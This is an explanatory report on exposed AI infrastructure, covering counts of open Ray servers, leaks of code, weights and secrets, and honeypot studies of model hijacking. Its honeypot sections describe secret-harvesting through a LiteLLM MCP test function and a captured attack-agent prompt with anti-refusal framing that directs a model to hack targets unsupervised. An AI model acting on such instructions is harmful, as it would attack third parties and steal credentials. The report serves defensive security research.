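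### Counting Ray servers

The counts differ most for Ray. In March 2024 the security company Oligo, which had found attackers using exposed Ray clusters, described thousands of compromised servers in a blog post. In TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, it gave a lower figure of around 500 exposed addresses, which might belong to hundreds of organisations. Hou and colleagues found 365 Ray Serve pages in April 2025. Seven months later, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers.

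The 365 Ray Serve pages that Hou and colleagues counted give almost no information about exposed Ray dashboards. Ray Serve is the part of Ray that answers requests to a finished model, and they recognised it by its page title and its usual port, 8000. The dashboard has a different title and port, and a cluster can have an open dashboard without a Ray Serve page.

Oligo's two statements from 2024 may both be true. A Ray cluster usually has one dashboard for all its machines, so 500 addresses could represent several thousand compromised machines. That is still far below 230,000, which would require an average of 460 machines per cluster, with each machine separately visible on the internet.

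The size of the increase depends on which of Oligo's starting figures is used. Growth from 500 addresses to 230,000 would be 460-fold. Lumelsky and Elbaz give the earlier number as a few thousand, which implies growth closer to 100-fold, but their chart's caption says tenfold. They also give the current total as both "more than 230,000" and "over 200,000". They credit the chart to Shodan, acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, and say that only a portion are confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

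Old records are probably not the main problem with Shodan's count of 230,000 for Ray. If that data were as accurate as Censys estimates for Shodan in general, about 156,000 of those records would have been live. A loose fingerprint could inflate the count far more, as it did with CODESYS, where Shodan's count was about 80 times too high. Decoys, or honeypots, could do the same, as the LiteLLM scan showed. The labels meant to identify honeypots can also be wrong. SANS Internet Storm Center's *The strange case of Great honeypot of China* reports that Shodan's count of honeypots in one Chinese academic network jumped from about 600 addresses to over 7.5 million within a month or so, probably by mistake.

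Scans may also overcount servers by recording the same address more than once. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name that used two IP addresses. They took this for mass-produced hosting from a common template, but machines that answer on every port would produce a similar pattern. If Shodan recorded a Ray page on hundreds of ports of the same machine, a count of records would include that machine as hundreds of "servers". Lumelsky and Elbaz's chart counts "instances", which may not each have their own address.

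Two other counts are lower than Oligo's, but they don't settle how many Ray servers were exposed. In October 2025, a month before Oligo's report, Censys found only 164,088 addresses across all 44 AI products in its survey. Both figures can be right only if Ray was not one of the 44 or if many of Oligo's servers shared addresses. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198 · Anyscale · Ray* lists about 2,100 instances vulnerable to a different Ray flaw, which affects every version before 2.52.0, but doesn't explain the count. If the count dates from late November 2025, when the flaw became public and few operators had upgraded, it should include most exposed Ray servers, yet it is about a hundredth of Oligo's total.

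At the other extreme, an August 2026 post from FOFA's account reported more than a million results for Ray dashboards. The post appears in Intruder's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), which collects social media posts about that flaw. FOFA's post is weak evidence because it advertises the company's search engine, and because the index has so many old and duplicate records.

Oligo saw at least several hundred exposed Ray addresses in 2024, and by late 2025 a Shodan search for Ray returned more than 200,000 results. The number of real clusters could have grown a great deal in between, but these counts can't show by how much. To find out, someone would have to send a random sample of the results a request that only Ray answers correctly, remove machines that give the same reply on many ports, and then count clusters. Decoys would still be hard to exclude, because a good one answers just as Ray does.

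### Owners, contents and missing servers

An index usually shows which company owns a block of addresses, but often not who operates the server. Hou and colleagues traced 88,257 services to Amazon, whose cloud customers range from hospitals to students. They traced many others to Cloudflare and Akamai, which relay traffic for other people's websites. The operators of industrial equipment are also hard to identify. According to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 70% of exposed industrial systems are on consumer and mobile networks, where addresses are often registered to the telephone company.

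Scans also miss servers. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys detects 98% of services on the ten most common ports but only 62% across all ports. Most websites respond only to a request that includes their name, so a scanner that has only an IP address can't find them. Some networks block scanners. Decoys and duplicates can inflate a count that also leaves out real servers, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

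A count also doesn't distinguish important servers from trivial ones. A student's Ollama server hosting a free model adds one to the total, and so does a hospital's server hosting a model trained on patients' letters. Their page titles and headers may be identical. Model names sometimes give a hint, and the replies to Marr's "Hello" suggested that some servers handled medical data or managed a company's cloud systems. Confirming this would have required asking the models questions, which Marr decided would be wrong.

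## What research material has been found in the open

Marr only sent "Hello". A smaller number of researchers and journalists have looked at the files inside exposed systems, usually at one company at a time. They have found source code, model weights, training data, experiment records, staff messages, users' conversations, and secrets (passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems). Microsoft and Anthropic have publicly confirmed their leaks. In the other cases, the evidence is mostly the finder's own account, and many of the finders sell security products.

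### Source code

On March 30, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant, without exposing any server. The company distributes the program through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Developers who want to keep such code private usually use a tool to compress and scramble it before release. The same tool can produce a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code back to the original. Version 2.1.88 included its source map, which, according to The Hacker News (2026), gave access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

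The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and announced it on X on March 31. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that within hours people had copied the code to several repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. By the time Anthropic withdrew the package, according to *Inside Claude Code*, users had made more than 40,000 forks (their own copies on GitHub). Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

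The package contained no model weights. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends its requests to a model elsewhere, so the code alone doesn't give anyone a copy of Claude. Readers found what looked like unreleased features in the code. To prevent the leak, somebody would have had to check the list of files before release. A firewall would not have helped, because Anthropic meant the public to download the package.

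### Model weights

While following attackers through hijacked Ray clusters in November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a single server that gave access to a company's code, models and datasets. The server had a network mount, a folder stored on another machine that appears to be on the server's own disk. Training clusters often have one because every machine needs the same code and data. This one held a 240 GB compressed archive, which they describe as everything the company had been doing for the past few years. Ray itself stored none of it, but anyone who could send the cluster a job could use it to read the folder, provided the account running Ray had permission.

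Lumelsky and Elbaz don't name the company or report how long the server was open, whether the owner has closed it, or whether anyone copied the archive, so outsiders can't check their description. Intruders did control the server and could easily have copied the archive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary for a rented machine, moves 240 GB in about half an hour, and in one attack the researchers saw an intruder's remote command line stay open for 22 hours. But the intruders were mainly mining cryptocurrency and may not have cared what the archive contained. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw the weights of companies' own models on some other hijacked machines, but again reported no theft.

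Microsoft's best-known leak also began with model weights, though these were meant to be public. Microsoft researchers had stored some image recognition models in Azure, the company's cloud service, and put a download link on GitHub. The link contained a SAS token, a signed piece of text that grants access to storage. Whoever creates the token chooses which files it covers, what visitors may do with them and when it expires. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that this token covered the whole storage account, including 38 TB of other data, and let visitors change and delete files as well as read them.

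Anyone with the link could therefore have replaced the models. Wiz says they were in the pickle format, so the replacements could have carried an attacker's commands. People who trusted Microsoft's page would have had no reason to suspect the files. Neither company reports that anybody tried this.

The researchers published the link on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to October 2051, presumably because the download had stopped working. Like the hospital researcher who opened her firewall to load a dashboard, this person fixed a problem by changing a setting that gave no sign of its danger. Azure's settings still showed the account as private. SAS tokens of this type are made on the user's own computer and Azure keeps no list of them, so an administrator could not have looked this one up.

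Wiz reported the link on June 22, 2023, after it had been exposed for almost three years, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later. According to Microsoft (2023), its scanner had already detected the link, but the finding was mistakenly labelled a false positive.

### What a thief can do with each part

The archive on the Ray server would have been unusually valuable to a thief because it combined code, weights and data, each of which is less useful alone.

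Weights are the most directly useful material to a thief, since the owner has already paid for the training. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights) and its tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. Teams usually keep both in small files next to the weights, and a model adapted from a public one has the same architecture as the original. The thief can then run the model without paying for access or being monitored, train it for other purposes, and make it stop refusing dangerous requests. The owner can't disable stolen weights the way they could cancel a stolen key.

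The harm from a stolen model depends on the model. The largest ones need expensive machines, so fewer people could use a stolen copy. The hospital's model would run on much cheaper hardware, but most of its ability comes from free weights that the thief could download legally. The greater danger from stealing the hospital's model is to patients. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, so someone who questioned it for long enough might recover parts of real letters.

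A competitor can learn from source code how a team prepares its data, trains its models and tests them, but still needs the data and computing power to produce a model. The same code may be more useful to an intruder, since it can reveal programming errors, the addresses of internal systems and sometimes passwords.

Hyperparameters are the settings that a team chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. They can't produce a model without the data and the code. A rival that already has both can learn from a record of hundreds of runs which settings failed, and avoid the expense of trying them again. That expense may be very high for a large model trained from scratch, but for the hospital's model, public guides would suggest settings about as good.

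Training data can be useful even to a thief with no interest in AI. The hospital's letters contain names and diagnoses, which are enough for blackmail or fraud. A competitor might also want them, because few hospitals would share such letters, whereas much of the text used to train general models is already on the web.

### Training data and experiment records

Scans find many open experiment trackers, but little evidence has been published about what they contain. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that Charan Akiri, a lead security engineer at Reddit, found thousands of machine learning tools that anyone on the internet could interact with, some of them belonging to large technology companies. Akiri said the tools "can include" training datasets, hyperparameters and sometimes raw data, which supports the claim that some datasets were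 open. Although datasets appear in the headline's count, the article counts only tools, so it does not establish how many datasets were open.

*CloudSEK's AI Infrastructure as a Strategic Target in Modern Cyber Conflict* (2026) describes a three-day search by CloudSEK, a company that sells threat monitoring, for experiment trackers and similar platforms. Its researchers found more than 80 that were publicly accessible, as well as more than 100 credentials for such platforms in public code on GitHub.

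Some of the platforms showed their full dashboard without asking for a login. Others had a login page but let any visitor create an account. The researchers registered on one under a made-up name and got in. The scans described earlier would have counted such a server as protected, because it would have refused a request without credentials.

Once inside, CloudSEK's researchers could see project names, past and current training runs, each run's settings, and where the datasets and models were stored. Opening those files may require a separate password, but a thief doesn't need it if the tracker fetches files for its users, as MLflow can. Otherwise, the thief still learns which of a company's many storage folders to target.

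CloudSEK doesn't break the 80 platforms down by owner or by the sensitivity of what they held. Some could be abandoned tests or decoys.

### Secrets

Secrets turn up in places where people did not realize they were publishing them. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied small applications that people publish on model hubs, which are websites for storing and sharing AI models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, which calls these applications Spaces. An application might need a key to a database or a paid service. The hubs advise developers to enter the key on a settings page and refer to it by name in the code, rather than write the key in the code itself, which other people can often read.

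The key can leak even if the developer does this. When the application starts, the hub replaces the name with the real key. If the program then prints its settings, or an error message that includes the key, the key ends up in the runtime log, which records the program's output. Gu and colleagues found that several hubs had made these logs public. The logs also contained text that users had typed into the applications.

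Researchers collected the code, container images and descriptions of 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025, and wrote a program to search them. It flagged 936 applications, about one in a thousand, that had followed the official advice but might still be leaking credentials through their logs. These were candidates for manual checking rather than proven leaks, but the researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed many of them. Counting other routes, including keys written directly in the code, they found thousands of applications leaking credentials. The hubs also let people duplicate an application with its code, which copies any key written there.

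Training data can contain secrets as well. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a search of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets, which found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Ayrey's employer, Truffle Security, makes software for finding leaked secrets.

This number is weaker evidence about AI teams than it seems, because many public datasets are collections of web pages and other people's code. A key in one of them may belong to somebody who has never used Hugging Face and who first leaked it somewhere else. The dataset makes the leak worse by preserving the key and distributing it to everyone who downloads it. Affected datasets contain an average of 37 working keys each, which seems more likely to result from bulk copying than from individual researchers accidentally leaving in their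 own.

One of the keys gave access to 393 GB of personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. The estimate is plausible, since it works out to about 1,300 characters per person, enough for a name, an address and some further details. A key is usually only a few dozen characters long, so measuring the leak by the size of the exposed text would miss nearly all of it.

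Microsoft's storage account is a similar case. Apart from the models, its known contents were backups of two employees' computers. The Stack reports that Wiz searched only a small part of the data and found logins for Git, Azure, Docker and Slack, private keys for remote login, and keys to other Azure storage accounts. Microsoft says the leak put no other internal services at risk. Both claims could be true if the credentials had expired or the services had further protection, but Microsoft doesn't say which.

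Lumelsky and Elbaz found that intruders had taken secrets from the hijacked Ray clusters, including the login for a MySQL database, which they copied from a job's settings. The login gave full control of a database behind an application in everyday use, and was probably worth more to a thief than the few hours of computing on the cluster.

### From an open notebook to private weights

Suppose the hospital keeps its finished weights in a private repository on Hugging Face. The researcher's notebook needs an access token to download them. She may have typed the token into the notebook, or Hugging Face's login program may have saved it in a file in her home folder.

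Her notebook server is then open to the internet without a login. A stranger who finds it can read the training scripts, a few sample letters and the token, but the weights aren't on the machine that day. The hub treats anyone who presents the token as the researcher, so the stranger can look up which account it belongs to, list the private repositories that account can open, and download the weights. If several departments share the hospital's account on the hub, the list may include models unrelated to this notebook.

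The download doesn't pass through the hospital's firewall, because the files go directly from the hub to the thief. It looks like a researcher fetching her own model from a new address. Taking the notebook server offline afterwards doesn't cancel the token. If the token also permits changes, the thief can upload altered weights, and the hospital's model server may load them the next time it starts.

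No known published case follows this route from beginning to end, but researchers have carried out its main steps separately. In a test attack, Hawkins used a login from a notebook to reach a model in an MLflow registry. CloudSEK's researchers used leaked credentials to log in to an experiment platform and list its models. They add that developers rarely replace such keys, which often stay valid for a long time.

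The damage depends mostly on what the token permits. A token that can read only one repository exposes one model, and an expired token exposes nothing. Microsoft now recommends that storage links give access to as few files as possible and last an hour or less, whereas its own researchers had allowed full control of everything for thirty years. But short lifetimes are awkward for public download pages and for week-long training jobs, which have to request new credentials as they run.

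The only way to cancel a SAS token of the kind in Microsoft's link is to replace the account key that signed it, which also disables every other link signed with that key, including those colleagues are legitimately using. Microsoft cancelled the token on June 24 and did not put a new one on GitHub until July 7.

### Internal messages and drafts

The two backups in Microsoft's storage account contained more than 30,000 messages from Teams, the company's chat program. Wiz counted 359 Microsoft employees among the senders. Microsoft describes the material as messages between two former employees and their colleagues, which is consistent with Wiz's account but leaves out how many people were affected. Most of the 359 had no control over the leak because someone else had backed up the conversation.

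Messages can reveal more than code about what a team thinks of its own work, including failed experiments and doubts about a product. They may also contain passwords shared between colleagues. Wiz published only one redacted conversation, so it is unknown how much of this the exposed messages contained.

On March 26, four days before the Claude Code mistake, Nolan (2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were publicly accessible. The files were in the system that the company used to publish parts of its website. They included images, PDFs, details of an exclusive event for chief executives, and a draft blog post about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet announced. Anthropic closed public access to the files the same day Fortune (2026) told it about them. It attributed the leak to human error in configuring the system and called the material early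 drafts.

A draft announcement gives competitors some warning of a new model but doesn't help them build one. Both of Anthropic's leaks came from systems built to publish things online, so a scan for exposed notebooks, trackers and Ray dashboards would not have found either.

### User data

After the Chinese AI company DeepSeek suddenly became famous in January 2025, Wiz examined its security from the outside. The researchers found about 30 internet addresses belonging to the company, most of them harmless, such as the chat page and the documentation. They then checked less common ports and within minutes found a ClickHouse database that had no password. ClickHouse is a program for searching large volumes of records, and companies often use it for logs.

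One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from January 6, 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, keys to DeepSeek's services and details of how its internal systems fit together. A visitor had full control of the database and could have altered or deleted the records. Wiz warns that, depending on the database's settings, a visitor might also have been able to use it to read passwords and other files from the server. Wiz didn't try this, and says it ran nothing more intrusive than requests to list what was there. Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says* quotes Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, as saying that DeepSeek took the database down in less than an hour.

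The database Wiz describes held operational records of DeepSeek's service, including conversations, keys and technical details. Wiz describes no weights or training sets, although the database is often cited as a leak of AI secrets. The exposure would have most directly harmed DeepSeek's users. DeepSeek's research would have been at risk mainly if one of the keys or files on the server had given access to other systems.

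The difference between user data and research data is clearer in the case of 302.ai, which resells access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found one of the company's Azure storage folders open to the public. Tech Times' *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the folder held 17.6 million files. At 22.7 TB, it was nearly 95 times the size of the archive on the Ray server, but about 98% of it was images, videos and audio, much of that apparently generated by customers.

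The more sensitive material must have been in the remaining 2% or so. There were more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, and more than 26,000 ZIP files of conversations and their attached documents. Several logs came from the customer support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

Tech Times also reports that the leak included documents on the development of large language models, and others that somebody appeared to have uploaded for private analysis. If customers uploaded the documents on model development as well, the leaked research was theirs and not 302.ai's. A team that secures all its own servers can still leak an unpublished paper this way if one member asks an outside service to summarise it. The companies that make the models weren't breached, so a customer who had checked only those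 companies' security would have missed the weakness.

### What the published cases leave out

The cases differ widely in how much is known about the time before the finder arrived.

| Leak | Finder | Time open | Closed | Copying by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link | Wiz | Almost three years | Two days after the report | None reported |
| DeepSeek's database | Wiz | Unknown; earliest log from January 6, 2025 | In less than an hour | Suspected, no evidence |
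| Archive on a Ray server | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Unknown | Unknown | Intruders controlled the server; no report that they took the archive |
| Anthropic's drafts | Reported by Fortune | Unknown | The day Fortune gave notice | None reported |
| Claude Code | Chaofan Shou | Released March 30, found March 31 | Promptly | More than 40,000 forks |
| 302.ai's storage | Cybernews | Unknown | After the warning; time not given | No evidence |

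Copying is well documented only for Claude Code, because people did it in public. In the other cases, the lack of evidence is a weak reason to think that nobody copied the material. Azure records who has used a storage link only if the owner turned on logging for that account, which costs extra, and Microsoft doesn't say whether its researchers had turned it on. An outsider who finds an open database normally can't see who else has accessed it. Luttwak told Reuters that DeepSeek's database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. His guess is reasonable, since his own team needed only minutes, but Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* notes that there is no evidence anybody else did.

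The public also hears only about leaks that a finder chose to publish. Researchers who find a small firm's exposed notebook may just email the owner, and thieves have good reason to keep quiet. A leak at a well-known company makes a better story, and Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was in the news, so the case can't show that DeepSeek was more careless than its competitors. Security companies also tend to find the problems that their products address.

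Some of the contents also remain unknown because finders limit what they read. Wiz did this at DeepSeek, for good reasons, so its published description may leave out the most valuable files. Other reports may overstate the value of what was exposed, since a finder who sees a folder called "models" can't always tell whether it holds years of work or free downloads.

Gu and colleagues, like Ayrey, avoid part of this problem because they searched whole collections instead of picking out striking cases, so their counts can be turned into rates, such as one application in a thousand with a possible leak in its logs. But both collections consist of applications and datasets that people had deliberately made public. To get a comparable rate for private notebooks and trackers, somebody would have to open a random sample of strangers' servers and read their files.

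None of these cases includes a confirmed theft of a leading AI developer's weights. Such developers may protect their weights more carefully than material such as draft blog posts. A theft could also have gone unreported, since neither the thief nor the victim would be eager to announce it, and a victim without good logs might not know about it.

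## What decoy servers and traces of attacks show about the attackers

Operators often can't tell who has accessed an open server, so researchers also use honeypots, which are decoy servers, to study attackers. Nobody has an ordinary reason to use a decoy, so nearly every request comes from a scanner, an attacker or another researcher.

### How a decoy imitates an AI service

A decoy might pose as the hospital's Ollama server. It returns a stored list if a visitor asks which models it has, and if the visitor sends a prompt, it picks one of several dozen prepared answers and varies a few details so that repeated requests don't get identical replies. If the visitor tells it to download a file or run a program, it records the instruction and returns a plausible reply, but doesn't download or run anything.

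Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a decoy server that imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM, Jupyter and MLflow. They left out a real model because it would cost money to run, answer unpredictably and give attackers something to misuse. As a result, a visitor can recognize the decoy by asking a question that takes some reasoning, or by noticing that it answers in milliseconds when a real model needs seconds.

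Wiz let intruders get further in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. At least some of its decoys apparently ran the real software, because Wiz could watch intruders start programs on them.

With either design, the traffic shows what attackers want but not what operators have lost. An attempt to take a password from a decoy shows that someone wanted a password and thought such a server might hold one, but not how many passwords have been stolen from real servers. A decoy also attracts only people who are looking for the service it imitates, so an Ollama decoy reveals little about thieves who search for experiment trackers.

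### What one server recorded in eight weeks

InferD ran from May to July 2026, and the first visitors arrived within hours. It recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Of those addresses, 71% sent only one request, and many belonged to companies that scan the whole internet. Nearly two thirds of the requests were only for the front page or the list of models.

The most serious traffic was 601 requests from three addresses, all aimed at the LiteLLM decoy. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and it has a function for testing such a connection. The test may start a program that the request specifies, and each of the 601 requests supplied one for stealing secrets.

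On a real gateway, the program would have read the settings of everything running on the machine, looking for about 80 names that developers commonly give to keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other services. It would also have searched for about two dozen key formats, in case the owner had used an unusual name. It would then have read the gateway's configuration, asked the cloud provider for the machine's own credentials, and used them to open the online vaults where companies store passwords.

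The program disguised what it found as the description of a tool and returned it in the reply to the attacker's request. Security teams often look for theft by watching for connections that a server opens to unfamiliar addresses, but here the server would only answer an incoming request, as a gateway routinely does. To notice the theft, the owner would have to inspect the contents of the replies.

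Three days after the first version, a larger one arrived from different addresses, with added functions for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers on many machines. Somebody was still developing the program, although Hammouchi and Lenzini don't claim that the same people sent both versions. Wiz saw attackers on its own decoys use the same LiteLLM function, and the same trick for returning output, to install a cryptocurrency miner, so the method was in use beyond InferD. The underlying flaw, CVE-2026-42271, entered the KEV catalog in June 2026.

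Hammouchi and Lenzini had also prepared fake credentials, which nobody used. The researchers had not spread them where thieves collect credentials, and the harvesting program never ran, so this doesn't show a lack of interest among thieves. Because they had one server in one place, they describe the eight weeks as a test of the decoy and make no estimate for attackers in general.

InferD also has gaps for Jupyter and MLflow, the two tools it imitates that are most likely to hold AI research. It did not keep the code that visitors sent to its Jupyter decoy, and Hammouchi and Lenzini report no findings from the MLflow decoy.

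### How soon visitors arrive

Other decoys received visitors about as quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an April 2026 experiment with a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, disguised as a powerful AI server. Shodan listed it within three hours, much sooner than in Censys's test, and the first questions about its capabilities came an hour later. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, started in late October. The first malicious request arrived in less than five hours.

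The totals in these reports are harder to interpret. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, counted 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, mostly by sending "hi" or asking how many states the US has. GreyNoise thinks a professional attacker was looking for servers that would give access to commercial models. It attributes a smaller campaign, which tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, to researchers or bug bounty hunters. Very few people may therefore account for nearly all of the sessions.

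Lenhard classified 426,832 requests made over four weeks. Of these, 76.5% checked which models the server had, which version it ran and whether it was working. Another 7.5% looked for passwords and configuration files, 6.4% tried to exploit other software or relay traffic through it, and 5.8% used the model. Only about 6% of the 11,312 addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

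Many visitors now check first whether a server is a decoy. The most common test on Lenhard's servers was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with the numbers changed each time so that prepared answers would fail. One scanner that visited the Raspberry Pi added a similar check in the third week. The counts can't show how many people recognised a decoy and left before doing anything revealing.

### Why stolen model access pays

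Much of the inventory-taking looks like preparation for LLMjacking, the use of somebody else's language model without permission. According to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), the security company Sysdig introduced the word in May 2024 to describe thieves running paid models with stolen cloud credentials. It now also covers the use of open Ollama servers, which require no password.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business built on such access. Bots search the internet for open AI services, and other machines test them, on average two to eight hours after a public scan. A marketplace then sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price. The seller pays only for scanning and hosting, while the victim is billed the full price of the model use.

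Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Their count shouldn't be added to GreyNoise's, because both companies may have counted the same operation. One of GreyNoise's two busiest addresses is in the block that Cohen and Fogel attribute to the marketplace.

How much a victim loses depends on what the thief gains access to. The owner of a gateway pays the model providers for whatever the thief uses, while the owner of an Ollama server pays for electricity or machine rental and gets slower answers, which is easy to overlook. Clark's figure of up to $46,000 a day is a worst case that Sysdig modelled in 2024, and nobody is known to have received such a bill.

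Some hijackers want the model for ordinary work. Visitors to the Raspberry Pi asked it to write an erotic novel and to extract information from a microprocessor's documentation. Others use the model to attack third parties, Markovic (2026) reported in October in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. During the summer, a decoy run by the security company Symantec received the complete instructions for an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions.

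The operators evidently thought they had found a working model. They told it to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, scanning for new targets, breaking into them, stealing databases and credentials, and installing cryptocurrency miners. The request described about 74 tools, including one for attacking Jupyter servers. It also contained text meant to stop the model from refusing, for example by presenting password collection as routine development work.

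Besides saving these operators money, a stolen model makes their requests hard to trace to a paying customer, and no provider can close their account for abuse. The decoy ran nothing, so the capture doesn't show whether the agent ever broke into a real system.

Decoys can capture such plans in full because these model servers store nothing between requests, so the agent has to send its instructions, tools and conversation every time, according to Zenity Labs. In March 2026 their decoy received a prompt for Strix, a known AI tool for security testing, with instructions to attack a real French auction site. Clark describes somebody who used an open Ollama server for about eight and a half hours on June 12 to build a similar tool. That person aimed it only at private practice machines, so the tool may have been meant for legitimate testing, even though the person stole the computing power.

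Some evidence also comes from attacks outside honeypots. Anthropic (2026) reports that a hacktivist using stolen API keys kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic believes this would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

### How skilled the attackers are

Most visitors try only simple things, such as requesting a list of models, trying a well-known example key or looking for an unprotected password file. A smaller group knows the software well. On Wiz's LiteLLM decoys, intruders read the master key from the running program's memory because it wasn't in any file on the disk. On a Langflow decoy, an intruder hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named like the one Claude Code creates, which an administrator would probably not find suspicious.

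However, using good tools is weak evidence that an attacker is skilled. Anyone can get Strix or HexStrike AI, which gives a model more than 150 hacking tools. Zenity Labs recorded a person setting up HexStrike on one of its decoys without yet choosing a target. Another visitor, using OpenAI's coding agent, accidentally sent the name of their GitHub account.

All of these people also sent their full plans to a stranger's server without checking that it was real. Some are equally careless with their own machines. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports about 4,200 AI hacking tools open to the internet.

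### What attackers want most

Secrets were the most common target by number of attempts. Searches for passwords and configuration files on Lenhard's decoys came from 1,362 addresses, and use of the model came from 630. Many of the searches were probably routine, since scanners look for such files on every kind of web server. Attackers also mostly want secrets as a means to something else, such as running a paid model or renting machines on the victim's account. Ranking their aims by what they did after scanning is more useful.

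| Aim, most common first | What attackers did or tried to do | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Installed miners; ran prompts and attack agents on open model servers | Wiz, Clark, Zenity Labs |
| Paid model access | Looked for gateways to commercial models; resold access | GreyNoise, Cohen and Fogel |
| Secrets for other systems | Searched for cloud credentials and the contents of password vaults | Hammouchi and Lenzini, Lenhard |
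| Data | Instructed an agent to steal databases | Markovic |

Computing power ranks first among the attackers' aims because they took it on nearly every kind of decoy that could supply it or appeared to. TrendAI, for example, ran Langflow decoys from May 2025 to July 2026, captured 1,180 attempts to exploit one function and found a previously unknown set of mining tools. Attackers who hijacked Ray clusters also used them mainly for mining. The second and third aims rank close together, and one theft can serve both, because a LiteLLM gateway may hold keys to models and to a company's cloud account.

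Data may matter more to attackers than decoys can show. A decoy has no patients' letters to steal, and an intruder who finds an empty server may leave without revealing what they were looking for. Wiz notes that other researchers have linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks through the LiteLLM flaw. Such groups make money by locking or stealing victims' files.

A few visitors to Lenhard's decoys tried to replace the model that the server was offering. If this worked on a real server, the attacker would control the answers that the owner's applications received and could use them to attack the machines of developers who trusted the model.

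### Has anyone stolen weights or research code?

None of these honeypot studies reports that an intruder copied, or tried to copy, a private model or a team's research code. Visitors to InferD's Ollama decoy mostly named public models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, in sizes that run on a consumer graphics card. Anyone can download those for free, so the visitors presumably wanted a machine to run them on. But Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that people who scan for Ollama expect to find small public models. Someone looking for a company's private model would probably look elsewhere.

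Outside the honeypots, the closest published case is still the company archive on the hijacked Ray server, and no one has reported that the intruders took the archive.

Code has also reached strangers through a "free" AI service. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* (August 2026) describes a researcher's decoy model server that somebody found and passed on as part of such a service. A person then connected a coding agent to it and sent a real working session, including the contents of a conversation and output from their files. A criminal running the same kind of server would have received the same material without breaking into anything.

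Google's (2026) threat intelligence team had not seen government-backed or similarly advanced groups directly attack frontier models (the most capable ones) or generative AI products. It had often seen private companies try to extract models, which means sending a model many questions and training a copy on the answers. This reproduces some of the model's abilities without taking its weights. Google's statement covers a few months around the end of 2025 and only what its team could observe.

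One explanation for the lack of reported theft of model weights is that thieves prefer quick money. A cryptocurrency miner earns something on any machine, and a stolen key can be on sale within hours. To sell a private model, a thief needs a buyer who knows what it does and has the hardware to run it, and few such buyers would want the hospital's letter-writing model. Sysdig recorded an intruder driven by an AI model on a Langflow server. The intruder listed the storage folders it could open and then targeted files whose names suggested credentials, which fits this explanation.

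The other explanation is that copying leaves little trace. A cryptocurrency miner slows the machine and raises the bill until somebody investigates, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, and on an experiment tracker the theft looks like any other download. Someone who wants a particular company's model also doesn't need to scan the whole internet, so they would rarely come across a decoy. If they did, they could test whether it was real and leave. Hammouchi and Lenzini therefore treat the activity they record from sophisticated attackers as a minimum.

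Google's observation can support either explanation. It shows that some companies want their rivals' models badly enough to copy them, which gives them a motive to steal weights. But it also shows that they can get part of what they want through an ordinary paid account, with less risk than a break-in.

A preference for quick money explains the behavior of the large majority of visitors to these decoys well. But the decoys used so far would probably miss a few careful thieves with a particular target, so they provide very little evidence about them. Researchers could learn more by placing a fake private model in a decoy MLflow registry and recording who downloads it. If intruders ignored it, that would be fair evidence that opportunists don't care about model weights, but a thief looking for a particular victim would still never see it.

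## The case of Ray, 2023 to 2026

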